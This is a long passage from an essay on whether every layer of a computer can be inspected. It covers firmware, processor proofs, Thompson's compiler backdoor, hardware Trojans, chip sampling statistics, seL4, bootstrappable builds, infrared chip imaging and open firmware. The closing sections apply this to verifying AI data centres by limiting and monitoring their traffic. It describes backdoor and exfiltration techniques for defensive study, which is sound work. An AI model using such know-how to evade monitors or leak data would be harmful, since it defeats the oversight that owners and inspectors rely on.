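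Firmware usually comes with even less documentation. Suppose the inspector finds a routine in a BMC that copies part of main memory whenever a certain command arrives. The maker may have added it for debugging, or somebody may have planted it as a backdoor, and the code could be the same either way. She can explain exactly what it does without knowing whether it should be there. She could ask the maker, but she would have to decide whether to believe the answer.

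The owner can also write a specification. If it forbids the BMC to read main memory, any routine that does so violates it, whatever the routine's purpose. This works for a few clear requirements, but it is much harder to specify the correct behaviour of every routine in a device that somebody else designed.

### What proofs of processors cover

Instruction sets are among the best-specified layers, which makes processors good candidates for formal verification. Ploix and colleagues verified CHERIoT-Ibex, an open-source Microsoft processor design for small embedded devices, against a full specification of its instruction set. They proved that it always makes the memory reads and writes that the specification requires, in the same order, provided both start in the same state. They also proved that it keeps making progress as long as memory responds within a certain time.

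The work found about 30 bugs, most of them in new features for memory protection. Four broke the central rule that a program must not be able to expand its own access rights. The processor is much simpler than a server processor and has no branch predictor, virtual memory or built-in cache. Ploix and colleagues caution that no such proof can establish absolutely that a deployed processor is correct.

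Lee and Kang's *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (July 2026) presents a proof for a more complex design. Its cores predict branches and can run instructions out of order, as server processors do. The proof covers programs of any length and any number of cores. Lee and Kang designed the specifications and invariants, AI agents wrote most of the proofs, and a proof-checking program verified them. AI may help with this stage of inspection as well as with reading code.

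Lee and Kang describe their proof as the first of its kind for a design that engineers could turn into a circuit. But the proof leaves out caches and uses an abstract model of memory. The design also lacks register renaming and the ability to start several instructions at once, both standard in server processors. Intel uses formal verification on its own products, but nobody seems to have published a proof covering an entire commercial server processor.

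Such a proof would not necessarily exclude Spectre. Lee and Kang show that wrong predictions do not change a program's results, but Spectre doesn't change them either. It leaks information through timing, which their theorem does not cover. Mcilroy and colleagues make the same point about any processor verified only against its instruction set. To rule out these leaks, a prover would also need a model of the processor's hidden state and of how programs can measure it. They note that this is especially difficult when the design is secret.

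### One property instead of all behaviour

An inspector rarely needs to know everything a computer can do. She may only need to establish that no data leaves by a particular port. Many optical network links use one fibre to send and another to receive. If the sending fibre is missing and the receiving equipment cannot transmit, no microcode, firmware or hidden circuit can send data over that link. She can check both conditions without examining the 200 billion transistors in the processor.

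Most servers have to send some data, but the inspector can limit how much. Suppose a small device outside the server forwards one report of exactly 1,000 bytes at a fixed time each hour. Even a server under an attacker's control could send only about 8.8 megabytes a year through it, so a terabyte would take about 114,000 years. The inspector would have to examine the device thoroughly, along with the tools she uses to examine it. A 16-byte encryption key would still fit in a single report, so this limit protects large collections of data better than small secrets.

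Kim and colleagues proposed a similarly narrow defence against Rowhammer. Whenever the memory closes a row, their mechanism has a small random chance, *p*, of refreshing one of the two neighbours. It does not need to know which cells are weak or keep a list of busy rows. For a given neighbour, the chance of missing every refresh during *N* openings is

(1 − *p*/2)^*N*

With *p* at 0.001 and *N* at 139,000, this is about 6 × 10^−31. The team estimates that even under the most adverse conditions, the mechanism would fail only 9.4 × 10^−14 times a year, while slowing programs by an average of 0.2%.

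This assurance still depends on a physical assumption about how many openings it takes to flip a bit. *GPUHammer* notes that this number has fallen over time in computers' main memory. If it fell to 10,000, the chance of missing every refresh would rise to about 0.7%, and an attacker could try many times. The mechanism would have to refresh neighbours about 14 times as often to restore the original margin. An inspector could ignore most of the computer but would have to test the memory chips to choose a safe value for *p*.

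Checking a narrow property, such as what information leaves through one network port, also does not rule out leaks by other routes. Information could leave through a second port, and Mcilroy and colleagues cite research that recovered information from a device's electromagnetic emissions, power consumption and sound.

A property that is easy to state may still involve most of the machine. To check the claim "This server never reveals its encryption key" when the key is in main memory, the inspector has to consider the processor, the BMC and every device that can read that memory. The owner could instead put the key in a separate device that decrypts data on request and never releases the key. The inspector would then need to examine only that device to establish that the key stays secret, but someone who controls the server could still use the device to decrypt the data.

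## Must some layer always remain unexamined?

Outsiders have read at least part of every kind of layer in a computer, from microcode to the circuits, but on different machines. Nobody seems to have published an inspection of every layer of one modern computer. This may be only because the work is expensive and the makers are secretive. But there are four arguments that some part must always remain unexamined, however much anyone spends.

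### The inspector's own tools

An inspector cannot see a transistor or a microcode routine unaided. She needs a microscope, a computer to process its images and perhaps an AI model to interpret them, and each of these runs on its own computing stack. She can check these tools only with other tools, and if someone has rigged one of them to hide a particular fault, she may never find that fault.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, gave the classic example in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He altered a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he also made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes into every new copy of itself. After compiling this version once, he could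 remove the changes from the source code. The source code of both programs was then clean, but each new compiler still contained the changes and added the password.

According to Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, Thompson's compiler also altered the disassembler, so a victim who examined the machine code instead would not have seen the changes. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He expected such changes to be harder to find in lower layers, and a well-made one in microcode to be almost impossible to detect.

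*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2005) proposed a way to detect Thompson's attack in a suspect compiler whose source code is available. The inspector compiles that source code with a second, unrelated compiler. The resulting program should behave like the suspect compiler, although its machine code will be different. She then uses the new program to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, this second result should match it bit for bit, provided that compiling the same source code always gives the same output. A hidden change that copies itself would show up as a difference. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)* (Wheeler, 2009) outlined a later formal proof and demonstrations on several compilers, including the widely used GCC.

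A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, which the inspector must still read. The second compiler can have faults, or even a backdoor, as long as it does not insert the same hidden change. In the same way, an inspector who uses two microscopes, two disassemblers or two AI models will notice a fault that only one of the two hides.

The tools therefore have to be independent, meaning that whoever rigged one could not also have rigged the other to hide the same fault. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, suggests running a computation on devices from different suppliers, and says this would detect backdoors whose activation is "uncoordinated". Using different brands is not enough, since many brands of server contain the same company's management firmware. Using an older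 tool can help, because nobody could have rigged a microscope built in 2005 to recognise one particular chip designed in 2025, unless they updated its software later.

Suppose each of three tools has a 1% chance of hiding a given fault. If they are independent, the chance that all three hide it is one in a million. But if all three contain the same model of processor, and there is a 0.5% chance that someone has rigged that model to hide the fault, the chance that they all hide the fault is at least 0.5%, however many such tools the inspector adds.

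In a 2009 email exchange with Wheeler about *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Gadi Evron argued that the chain of trust goes on until "you take something on blind faith". Wheeler replied that the word "compiler" can be stretched to include other components, so that the method covers them too. The method can be applied to one component after another, but the risk never reaches zero because the inspector always relies on something she has not yet checked. That unchecked thing need not be part of the machine she is inspecting, so Evron's argument doesn't show that any layer of the machine must remain unexamined.

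### A machine that keeps changing

A large inspection takes so long that the machine may change before the inspection is finished. Suppose an inspector can check 50,000 lines of kernel code a day. Forty million lines would take her 800 days if the code did not change. Developers change roughly 12,000 lines a day, so checking those changes too would bring the total to nearly three years. If she could check only 10,000 lines a day, she would never finish, because the code would change faster than she could check it.

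The owner can end this race by freezing one version. Andrew Huang, a hardware designer who used to work in the chip industry, explains why this works well for software in *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, an essay on his site bunnie studios. Anyone can calculate a program's hash, a number that changes completely if a single digit of the program changes. Once experts have inspected a version and published its hash, an owner can confirm in seconds that her copy is the same. When a new version comes out, the experts inspect the changes and the older code those changes affect.

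Freezing a machine means its owner has to live with known flaws until somebody has inspected the repairs. It also requires evidence that the machine has stayed frozen between checks. Baker and colleagues list several ways to get this evidence for firmware. For example, a chip could contain a counter that goes up whenever the chip runs without properly signed firmware, or inspectors could send queries at random times, which the firmware must answer quickly. Both methods rely on the hardware beneath the firmware, so the inspectors have to examine that hardware first.

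Joanna Rutkowska, the security researcher who started the operating system Qubes OS, describes a harder case in *Intel x86 considered harmful* (2015). A module from Intel checks a computer's boot firmware at startup. Intel could in theory give its signing key to an intelligence agency, which could then make a malicious version and install it on one target's laptop. Researchers who studied ordinary laptops would never see it. Rutkowska has no evidence that this has happened, but she considers such a module "essentially impossible to discover".

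That is true of inspections that cover only the published version. An owner who compared her own flash chip with an inspected image while the malicious version was on the chip would see that the module had changed. Rutkowska's case is therefore a reason to check individual machines repeatedly, which is expensive in a large data centre but possible. An inspector can take as long as she needs to examine a frozen machine, so change during inspection does not leave any part permanently unexamined.

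### Keys that nobody may read

Many chips contain secret keys, which they use to decrypt data or prove their identity. If an inspector can read a key, a thief with the same equipment can read it too, so a computer that can be read completely cannot protect its keys. More money or a better AI would not remove this conflict, because keeping the key unreadable is part of the chip's purpose.

However, the inspector doesn't need to know a key to find out how it can affect the machine. She can examine the circuit that stores it, the wires leading from that circuit, and the firmware that can request it. If she shows that the key goes only to an encryption circuit, and that the machine has the required property for every possible key, her conclusion holds whatever the actual key is. A proof can cover all 2^256 values of a 256-bit key at once, as with the counter in the previous section.

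She still cannot tell from the chip whether anyone else knows the key. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, a research post from a blockchain organisation, explains that manufacturers commonly generate a key outside the chip and write it into the fuses. Whoever generates the key can keep a copy, and the key on the chip looks the same either way.

Flashbots would have the chip generate its own key from electrical noise and store it in a memory that only the generator can write to. An inspector could confirm this arrangement from the circuit. If the chip generates the key only after this inspection, the people who handled the chip earlier cannot have a copy. Huang likewise recommends that owners check the device, create the keys on it, and then seal it. Testing the generator's output could not replace inspecting its circuit, because a saboteur could make the generator produce numbers that look random but that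 he can predict.

In practice, sealing a chip against tampering interferes with inspecting it. Flashbots notes that infrared imaging needs access to the back of the chip, which common tamper-resistant coatings would cover. If the first inspector coats the chip after inspecting it, a second inspector can check that the coating is intact but not what is under it. Two parties who distrust each other would therefore have to inspect the chip together before sealing it.

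A computer's need to keep secrets does not justify hiding its code. Intel's microcode patches are encrypted, but they contain instructions, not the owner's keys. Intel could show inspectors a decrypted patch without revealing the separate key it uses to sign patches. The machine could still keep its owner's data secret, because only the key values have to stay unread.

### One chip destroyed, the others assumed alike

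Software inspectors can compare the copy they read with the copy a machine runs. Huang points out that no "hardware hash function" does this for chips. Since full imaging normally destroys a chip, inspectors have to infer that the chips in use match the ones they examined.

Examining one chip is enough to find a fault that is in every copy, but a saboteur at the foundry, the factory that makes the chips, could alter only some of them. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) gives the example of smart cards for logging in to a bank. The foundry could use a separate mask (the pattern it prints onto the silicon) for a few cards in each batch, and would not need to keep track of which ones.

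If 1% of a very large batch is altered and inspectors destroy 300 chips chosen at random, the chance that they miss every altered one is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

If about 1% of a batch of a million chips are altered, inspectors who destroy and examine 300 chosen at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming that they always recognise an altered chip. If only one chip in the million is altered, 300 samples have a 0.03% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the inspectors would have to destroy 950,000 chips.

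The number of altered chips in a batch matters more than their percentage. If inspectors destroy a share *f* of the batch and *a* chips are altered, the chance of missing them all is about (1 − *f*)^*a*. If 50 chips in 100,000 are altered, inspectors have to destroy about 9% of the batch to have a 99% chance of finding at least one. If five in 10,000 are altered, which is the same percentage, they have to destroy about 60%. Wu, Ganesan and colleagues (2015), in *TPAD*, give slightly lower figures of 8% and 58%, and conclude that destructive inspection works poorly when a saboteur alters only a few chips.

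The saboteur has a similar problem if he cannot choose who gets the altered chips. Flashbots proposes that inspectors and buyers both receive chips at random. If a data centre will use 1,000 chips from a large supply, a saboteur has to alter about 0.23% of the supply to have a 90% chance that the data centre receives at least one altered chip. Inspectors who destroy 2,000 random chips would then have a 99% chance of catching him. If he altered only one chip in a million, he would probably escape the inspectors, but the data centre would have only a 0.1% chance of receiving one.

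This makes random sampling far more useful than the one-in-a-million example suggests, but it is expensive. If each chip cost $30,000, the 2,000 destroyed chips would cost $60 million. At the imaging speed assumed earlier, one microscope would need nearly two years to examine every layer of one small chip, so 2,000 chips would take about 3,800 microscope-years. To finish in two years, inspectors would have to spend nearly $4 billion on microscopes at $2 million each.

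Baker and colleagues suggest ways to speed up chip inspection, such as using microscopes with many electron beams or scanning only the most important components. They also suggest using a separate copy of the chip for each layer, so that inspectors can image all the layers at once. Using separate copies works for learning the design, but it makes sampling less likely to catch altered chips. If a change is visible in only one of 15 layers, an inspector who examines one layer of each altered chip will usually look at the wrong layer. She would need about 15 times as many chips for the same chance of finding the change.

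Random allocation also fails if somebody can swap a chip afterwards. Huang lists couriers, customs officials and warehouse workers among the people who could tamper with a computer before it reaches its user. He adds that a saboteur could buy a product, alter it and return it in its original packaging for the seller to send to someone else. The abstract of *Trustable Hardware as a TOCTOU Problem* (2020) describes this weakness as a gap between "time of check" and "time of use". Owners can narrow the gap by sealing chips after allocation or by testing them where they will be used.

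Chips can also check themselves while they run, even if nobody has sampled them. Wu's team designed extra circuits that predict a property of each result, such as whether it has an odd or even number of ones, and compare the prediction with the actual result. The exact rule is set after manufacture, so the factory does not know how to get around it. In tests on a data-compression chip, the method detected 99.998% of simulated changes made by a saboteur who lacked detailed knowledge of the design.

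For a general-purpose processor, however, these circuits more than double the chip's area. They also fail to detect changes that leak information without altering any result, and the method relies on the original design being safe. The method makes a small number of altered chips less dangerous, but does not show that no chips have been altered.

The argument from samples is stronger than the others because it applies to the chips the owner will actually use. But it depends on the limits of today's microscopes, and no known law of physics rules out X-ray imaging fast enough for whole chips. Huang has estimated that a first working system for inspecting chips without destroying them would cost tens of millions of dollars and take a couple of years. He gave no detailed plan, and a demonstration would be a long way from imaging every chip in a data centre.

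### A finite object that people designed

The opposing case is that no layer has to remain unexamined, because a computer is a manufactured object with a finite number of parts. People designed all of them, wrote all of the firmware and supplied the factory with files that describe every layer of each chip. The makers could hand over these files, and inspectors could compare them with the machine. On this view, only cost or lack of access keeps outsiders from reading what they have not yet read, and either could change.

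Baker and colleagues come close to this position. They consider how rival states could check each other's large AI data centres, even if a government had recruited the chip designer and manufacturer to help it cheat. For each layer, they ask how inspectors could obtain the design, confirm it is authentic, test it for faults and deal with any they find. They drew on published work and 18 expert interviews, and say they could outline "plausible ways to address every implementation challenge we identified".

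They also propose making the layers smaller before inspecting them. A security expert told them that some hypervisors, programs that keep virtual machines apart, have tens of thousands of lines of code and could be suitable for high-stakes uses after extensive auditing. An operating system used only to verify compliance with AI rules could leave out many drivers and the graphical interface. Firmware that reports on itself might give false reports, much like Thompson's compiler, so they would physically examine the memory that stores its first part.

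AI inspectors might also make companies more willing to give access. A human inspector remembers the trade secrets she has seen, but Baker and colleagues note that the owners can wipe an AI's memory after the inspection. The AI could report only whether the machine passed. The two sides would still have to agree on a computer to run the AI on, which brings back the problem of the inspector's tools. Baker and colleagues are unsure when AI inspectors will be capable and reliable enough.

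None of this exists yet as a complete system. Baker and colleagues expect that parties could get around the technical checks until much more research and testing is done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing AI chips or servers would take one to three years, and introducing new chips with stronger security two to five. It also warns that there is little precedent for a fast processor that both sides trust. These are long delays for a government that wants an agreement soon, but they are not evidence that full inspection is impossible.

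The finite-object argument is weakest in assuming that a chip's makers can hand over the files. Flashbots explains that a chip designer often licenses parts such as the memory controller from other companies. The foundry also keeps the details of its manufacturing process confidential, and its contracts can forbid designers to publish their layout files. Perhaps no single company has both the complete files and the right to share them. Baker and colleagues suggest that disclosure may harm the companies less than it seems, since thieves have reportedly already stolen much of the leading AI chip designs. But inspectors might need agreements with a dozen companies in several countries, and any one of them could refuse.

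The best-known sceptics mostly describe practical limits. Huang writes that it is "practically impossible to verify modern hardware, whether open or closed source", and his remedy is to build simpler hardware. Rutkowska wrote in 2015 that outsiders could not audit the Management Engine because they lacked its compression dictionary, documentation and boot ROM, and she saw no way to disable it. Within a few years, other researchers had overcome most of these obstacles, and a layer that had looked permanently closed was largely open to inspection, although her warning has held up better for newer versions of the engine.

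Rutkowska was not arguing that people should give up. The Register (2015) reports that two months after publishing her paper, she gave a talk on practical ways to make such laptops reasonably trustworthy.

### When an unexamined part can change the outcome

For each of the four arguments, the table shows what would remain unexamined even if an inspector had unlimited money and the full help of every company involved.

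| Argument | What would remain | When it could still change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A small chance that all the tools hide the same fault | Somebody has coordinated the sabotage of tools that seem independent |
| Change | Nothing in the frozen version | Somebody alters the machine after the inspection without being noticed |
| Secrets | The values of the keys | Somebody else has a copy of a key |
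| Samples | The chips in use, until inspectors can image them without damage | An altered chip escapes the sample and reaches the user |

Something therefore always remains unexamined, even if it is only the inspector's last tool and the value of a key. That does not mean something unexamined can always change the outcome. Which unexamined parts matter depends on the property the inspector is checking.

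Rutkowska's definition of "trusted" helps to separate the two claims. She applies the word, ordinarily a compliment, to any component that can destroy the security of the whole system, so a good design has as few of these as possible. If a computer encrypts and authenticates all its data before the network card receives them, and a separate circuit stops the card from reading main memory, the card's firmware cannot read the data or alter them unnoticed. An inspector who wants to know whether the data stay confidential can then leave most of that firmware unread, although the card can still reveal how much the computer sends and when. If she wants to know whether the computer will always answer, she has to examine the card, because it can stop sending.

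Nobody can isolate the main processor in this way, since it carries out the encryption and everything else. Rutkowska's only suggestion for a processor with a backdoor is to run programs in an emulator, preferably one that imitates a different type of processor. She hopes that hostile code could not reach the backdoor through the emulator, but emulation would make the computer much slower.

To check that a calculation is correct, the owner can run it on three machines with independently designed and manufactured processors instead of fully inspecting one. A wrong answer will go unnoticed only if all three machines give it, which would take a shared fault or coordinated sabotage. Agreement between the machines is therefore good evidence for the result, even if each contains layers that nobody has read.

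The same arrangement makes secrets less safe. All three machines need the data to do the calculation, and a backdoor in any one of them could leak it. If each has a 1% chance of containing such a backdoor, the chance that at least one does is about 3%. The owner would still have to limit what can leave the machines, for example with the fixed hourly reports described earlier.

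## Can a computer be built small enough to inspect completely?

Nobody seems to have published a complete inspection of a small computer either, but designers have made some layers small or open enough to check. They have proved a kernel correct, rebuilt compilers from a few hundred bytes, published the designs of security chips and removed closed firmware from servers. Each approach removes something from the trusted computing base but still depends on the layers it doesn't cover.

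### A kernel with a proof

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel that handles only basics such as memory and access rights and leaves drivers to separate programs. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, gives its original size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is machine code in readable form. The test version of Linux that sk measured has about 3,500 times as much code.

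The researchers wrote a mathematical specification of the kernel and proved that the C code always follows it. The proof takes 200,000 lines to cover 7,500 lines of C. People wrote it, and a program checked every step. The proof also rules out buffer overflows and several other common programming errors, according to seL4's own website. Outsiders have repeatedly found errors of this kind in boot firmware.

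The kernel and its proof took about 25 person-years, including the design and a lot of new research. At that rate, Linux would take about 108,000 person-years. Later proofs should take less work because the tools now exist and AI agents can write much of the proof, as they did for Lee and Kang's processor. However, the work could grow faster than the code, since a large kernel has more parts that affect each other.

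The proof holds only under certain assumptions. The original paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler was correct. On some processors, automatic tools now check the compiled kernel against the C code, so a compiler altered in Thompson's way could not change the kernel unnoticed. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions. The assembly code, now about 340 lines on Arm processors, and 1,200 lines of boot code must be correct. People have reviewed both by hand. The hardware must also work as the formal model predicts. The proof that secrets do not leak does not cover timing, so it does not rule out Spectre attacks.

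The hardest of seL4's assumptions to meet on a server is that the machine has no devices with direct memory access, or that those devices never misbehave. A developer can verify the driver for a network card, but a fault in the card's closed firmware, or in the BMC, might still break the assumption. seL4 therefore gives much stronger assurance on a simple machine with few such devices than on an ordinary server.

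### Compilers from a few hundred bytes

Even a small system needs a compiler, which could contain a hidden change like Thompson's. Wheeler's method for detecting such a change requires a second compiler, while the bootstrappable-builds project starts without any compiler.

Linux distributions usually start with ready-made programs and use them to build everything else. The GNU Guix project estimates that these starting programs total about 250 megabytes and considers them next to impossible to audit. On x86 processors, its distribution can now start from a tiny program called hex0, which reads hexadecimal digits from a file, skips the comments and writes out the corresponding bytes. The source code of hex0 is in the same notation, so a reader can check each byte against the instruction it belongs to.

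Published sizes for this seed differ. It had 357 bytes when Nieuwenhuizen (2021) announced the first working version for Guix in *wip-full-source-bootstrap*. The project page of stage0-posix, the collection of tools that the seed builds first, lists 256 bytes. The difference may come from a later version or another type of processor. Either seed would fit on one printed page in hexadecimal.

The seed builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds the next one, until the chain reaches a simple C compiler and finally GCC. Every program after the seed is built from source code. An inspector no longer has to trust 250 megabytes of machine code, but she still has to read the source of every program in the chain, including GCC, which is very large.

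The chain also needs a kernel to run on. *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, GNU Guix's account of the work, lists the Linux kernel among the "daunting tasks" that remained. A related project, live-bootstrap, can start from a minimal kernel written in hex0. In this mode, the starting image contains only source code apart from the boot sector, the first code that the machine loads (Stefanik (2024), *Exclude bootstrap-seeds from kernel bootstrap images*). But the computer's boot firmware has to load that sector, and somebody has to prepare the image on another computer, which the project calls an unsolved problem. The processor also runs every step with its own microcode. An inspector who doubts the processor could repeat the build on an unrelated one and compare the results.

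### Precursor and inspection by infrared light

Andrew Huang has tried to make the hardware inspectable too. His Precursor is a handheld device for keeping secrets such as passwords. Its main chip is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of general-purpose logic that the owner configures as a processor. A saboteur at the factory does not know where on the grid the owner will place each circuit, so useful tampering is harder to prepare. FPGAs are expensive. A dedicated chip would be cheaper, but its buyer would normally have no way to look inside.

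Huang (2023) therefore developed Infra-Red, In Situ inspection (IRIS). Silicon blocks visible light but transmits infrared light at wavelengths of about 1,000 nanometres or more. IRIS shines infrared light through the back of a chip and photographs the circuits with a modified digital camera. The chip survives and can stay on its circuit board. According to bunnie studios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, Huang's automated machine takes seconds per square millimetre, so it can image a whole chip in minutes. An electron microscope, at the speed assumed earlier, would take 46 days to image a single layer of a one-square-centimetre chip.

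IRIS is faster because it records much less. Its images show details down to about a micrometre, roughly 45 times the size of the 22-nanometre features on one of Huang's test chips. Blocks of memory, processor cores and connection pads are easy to identify. On a 130-nanometre chip, IRIS has a reasonable chance of counting the logic gates. On the 22-nanometre chip, a gate may be only a few pixels across, and Huang estimates that IRIS could limit the unexplained logic in a region to a couple of dozen flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. IRIS can't show the individual wires between gates on either chip.

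Huang proposes to check the wiring with a scan chain, a test circuit that manufacturers already build into almost every chip. It links the chip's registers so that a tester can load a pattern of bits, let the logic process it and read out the result. A saboteur could add logic that detects the test and produces the right answers until it is over, but that logic takes up space, and IRIS limits how much is available. On the most advanced chips, Huang would need a test so demanding that evading it would take hundreds of extra gates.

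This combination should catch many changes that either method alone would miss. It would probably catch the simplest version of the Ibex Trojan described earlier, because a replacement cell that looks right still produces wrong outputs in a scan test. An analogue trigger like A2's is harder to catch, because it is small enough to fall within IRIS's margin of error and a scan test might never activate it. Huang describes the assurance as probabilistic. The method also needs the manufacturer's cooperation, since manufacturers keep their test patterns secret and often disable the scan chain before they sell the chip.

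A saboteur could hide a few kilobytes of memory in a chip and keep it switched off until a program writes a secret sequence to it. Searching every address would not reveal this memory, and it would hardly change the chip's size or power use. *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunnie studios, 2026) shows that infrared images of a 22-nanometre chip would expose it. A saboteur with special access to the factory might still be able to add one row to an existing block, which would hide at most a few dozen bytes. That is too little for much of a program, but it could hold a 256-bit encryption key, which takes 32 bytes.

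### A chip designed for inspection

The chip in those images is the Baochip-1x, which Huang designed as a cheaper basis for devices like Precursor. Its package leaves the back visible to infrared light. According to bunnie studios' *Baochip-1x*, the source code for every part that computes on data is public. The closed parts include the framework for the internal bus, the USB interface's physical circuits, the clock generator and the voltage regulators.

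Huang compares these parts to wires because data should pass through them unchanged. Testers can check this from outside for many inputs, but he concedes that they cannot rule out a backdoor. An internal bus is a particularly sensitive place for one because it carries data between the processor and memory. The silicon also contains a closed Arm processor, chosen by Crossbar, the company behind the original design. Huang could afford to make the chip only by adding his own processor to unused space in that design. Anyone inspecting the Baochip would have to confirm that the Arm processor stays off.

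Certification can also discourage openness. Security evaluators may rate a flaw as more serious if public source code makes it easier to find, so an open chip can score worse than a closed one with the same flaw. Banks and governments often buy only certified chips. The Baochip is nevertheless on sale, though not yet in large numbers. The first evaluation boards left the factory on 26 June 2026, according to Huang's update *Dabao Boards Are En Route & New BIO Tools!* (2026).

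### Open designs, closed factories

Larger companies have also published designs for security chips. OpenTitan is a root of trust, a chip that checks the first code a computer runs. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) says that a version made by Nuvoton now ships in Chromebooks and that Google expects to have it in its data centres later in 2026. The project took about seven years. More than 40,000 tests run on the design every night and exercise over 90% of its code, although a test can exercise a line without revealing a fault in it.

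Caliptra is a similar design that chip makers build into larger chips such as processors. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started it in 2022. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), written for Microsoft, gives its size as 1,640,145 logic gates. If a gate has four transistors, that is about 6.6 million transistors, or 0.002% of the number in NVIDIA's Rubin. Someone who looked at one transistor a second would finish in 76 days. Independent firms have formally verified parts of the design, and the test results are public.

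Both projects leave out parts that a working chip needs. *OpenTitan*, by lowRISC, the non-profit company that maintains the project, explains that a chip maker also needs analogue circuits, memories and power components, which are proprietary and typically closed. These include some of the most sensitive circuits, since the analogue block provides the clocks, the random-number generators and the sensors that detect tampering, according to OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification*. A saboteur who could predict the random numbers might be able to work out keys that the open part of the chip creates. The CHIPS Alliance's specification for Caliptra likewise excludes analogue circuits, the foundry's components and testing after manufacture from its scope.

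Anyone can search the published design for a backdoor, but it is harder to check that a finished chip follows that design. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the main risk of hardware Trojans in the design and manufacturing stages. Publication helps mostly with the design stage. The projects publish a description of the chip's logic, which the manufacturer turns into a physical layout using the foundry's own cells. An inspector would still need confidential files to compare the chip with that layout under a microscope, as the Bochum researchers did with their four chips.

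Outsiders have tested the finished OpenTitan chip in other ways. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes how researchers opened production chips, fired lasers at them to cause errors and checked whether the chips' activity revealed keys. These tests show how well the chip resists an attacker who has it in a laboratory. They would reveal a deliberate change to the chip only if it affected the behaviour being tested.

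Even with a perfect root of trust, somebody still has to inspect the firmware it approves and the rest of the silicon.

### Servers with fewer blobs

An owner can also remove or disable closed programs on a powerful machine. The HAP bit and me_cleaner do this for parts of the Management Engine, and OpenBMC can replace closed BMC firmware on supported boards. Other projects replace boot firmware.

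Oxide, which builds its own servers around AMD processors, has eliminated conventional UEFI firmware. A small loader starts the company's operating system, which sets up the hardware itself and then stays in control. Oxide wanted to avoid the usual handovers between startup programs, because each program can leave hidden settings that affect the next.

It cites an example from Google, which replaced some UEFI firmware with a small version of Linux called LinuxBoot. The main operating system then could not find a hardware table in its old location, so it failed to detect any of the machine's devices. Google's engineers passed it the table's new address, but the emergency system that saves crash reports did not receive the address and stopped working. Anyone who removes a closed layer therefore also has to find out what depended on it.

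Oxide's approach still leaves AMD's firmware running on small processors inside the main chip. These processors start first, and Oxide says they are outside its control. In an earlier generation, according to coreboot's *AMD Family 17h in coreboot*, AMD's security processor runs its boot ROM, then verifies and runs another program from the flash chip, all before the main cores start. Details of the security processor's firmware are available only under a confidentiality agreement, according to coreboot's *AMD Platform Security Processor (PSP) Firmware Integration Guide*. Oxide relied on at least one AMD manual with the same restriction, so outsiders can't compare Oxide's code with that manual.

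Coreboot can run on servers that somebody else designed, but porting it takes work. The firmware company 3mdeb adapted it to a Gigabyte board with a processor from Turin, AMD's newest server generation at the time. 3mdeb's *AMD PSP blob analysis on Gigabyte MZ33-AR1 Turin system* (2025) reports that the binaries AMD had published were not enough to start the main processor. The engineers had to insert coreboot into Gigabyte's firmware image. 3mdeb's *Porting Gigabyte MZ33-AR1 server board with AMD Turin CPU to coreboot* (2025) describes how they also had to copy a block of memory settings from that image.

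AMD's openSIL project replaces AGESA, the company's closed code for initialising the silicon, with open code. Mujtaba reports in *AMD Confirms openSIL Support For Zen 6 Ryzen “Medusa” CPUs* that AMD planned openSIL support for Venice, its new server processor, in 2026 and for desktop models in the first half of 2027. 3mdeb's *MSI PRO B850-P coreboot port* (2026) describes an existing desktop board that combines openSIL with coreboot. The board still uses AMD's own program for starting the graphics and a TPM that runs in AMD's closed security-processor firmware.

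| Project | What it replaces | Closed parts that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Oxide's servers | UEFI boot firmware | AMD's boot ROM, the firmware on its internal processors, microcode |
| coreboot on the Gigabyte server | Much of the board maker's boot firmware | The same AMD parts, other AMD binaries and the board's memory settings |
| openSIL with coreboot on the MSI desktop | AGESA as well as the board maker's boot firmware | AMD's security-processor firmware, its graphics program, microcode |

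Disks and other devices still have their own firmware in all three cases. An inspector would have much less closed code to examine than on an ordinary server, but the remaining code includes the first program to run and the microcode beneath every other program. The processor is also as large as before.

### Small machines and large models

The most inspectable machines are far too small for advanced AI. The Baochip has 2 megabytes of working memory and runs at 350 megahertz. Rubin has up to 288 gigabytes of attached memory, about 140,000 times as much. At one byte per parameter, a language model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs a gigabyte, about 500 times the Baochip's memory.

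Designers could make a larger chip inspectable by repeating one simple core many times, so that inspectors had only one design to understand. Huang recommends chips with features of 22 to 28 nanometres for high-value security work, partly because IRIS can still limit the hidden logic in them. An AI accelerator built this way would need far more silicon and electricity than Rubin for the same work. A company competing to build the best model would be unlikely to accept that, and a government might not either.

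A compromise is to leave the large machine mostly uninspected and route everything that enters or leaves it through a small, thoroughly inspected device. The inspector then makes claims only about that traffic. The device could limit the amount of data, as in the earlier example of hourly reports. It could also reject messages in the wrong format or keep a record that the large machine cannot alter.

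It would not have to be fast. Suppose a data centre answers a million questions a day and each answer has 500 tokens of about four bytes. That comes to 2 gigabytes a day, or 23 kilobytes a second. A processor as slow as the Baochip's would have about 15,000 clock cycles for each byte. The accelerators inside the data centre exchange far more data with each other, so a device between them would have to be much faster and would probably be harder to inspect.

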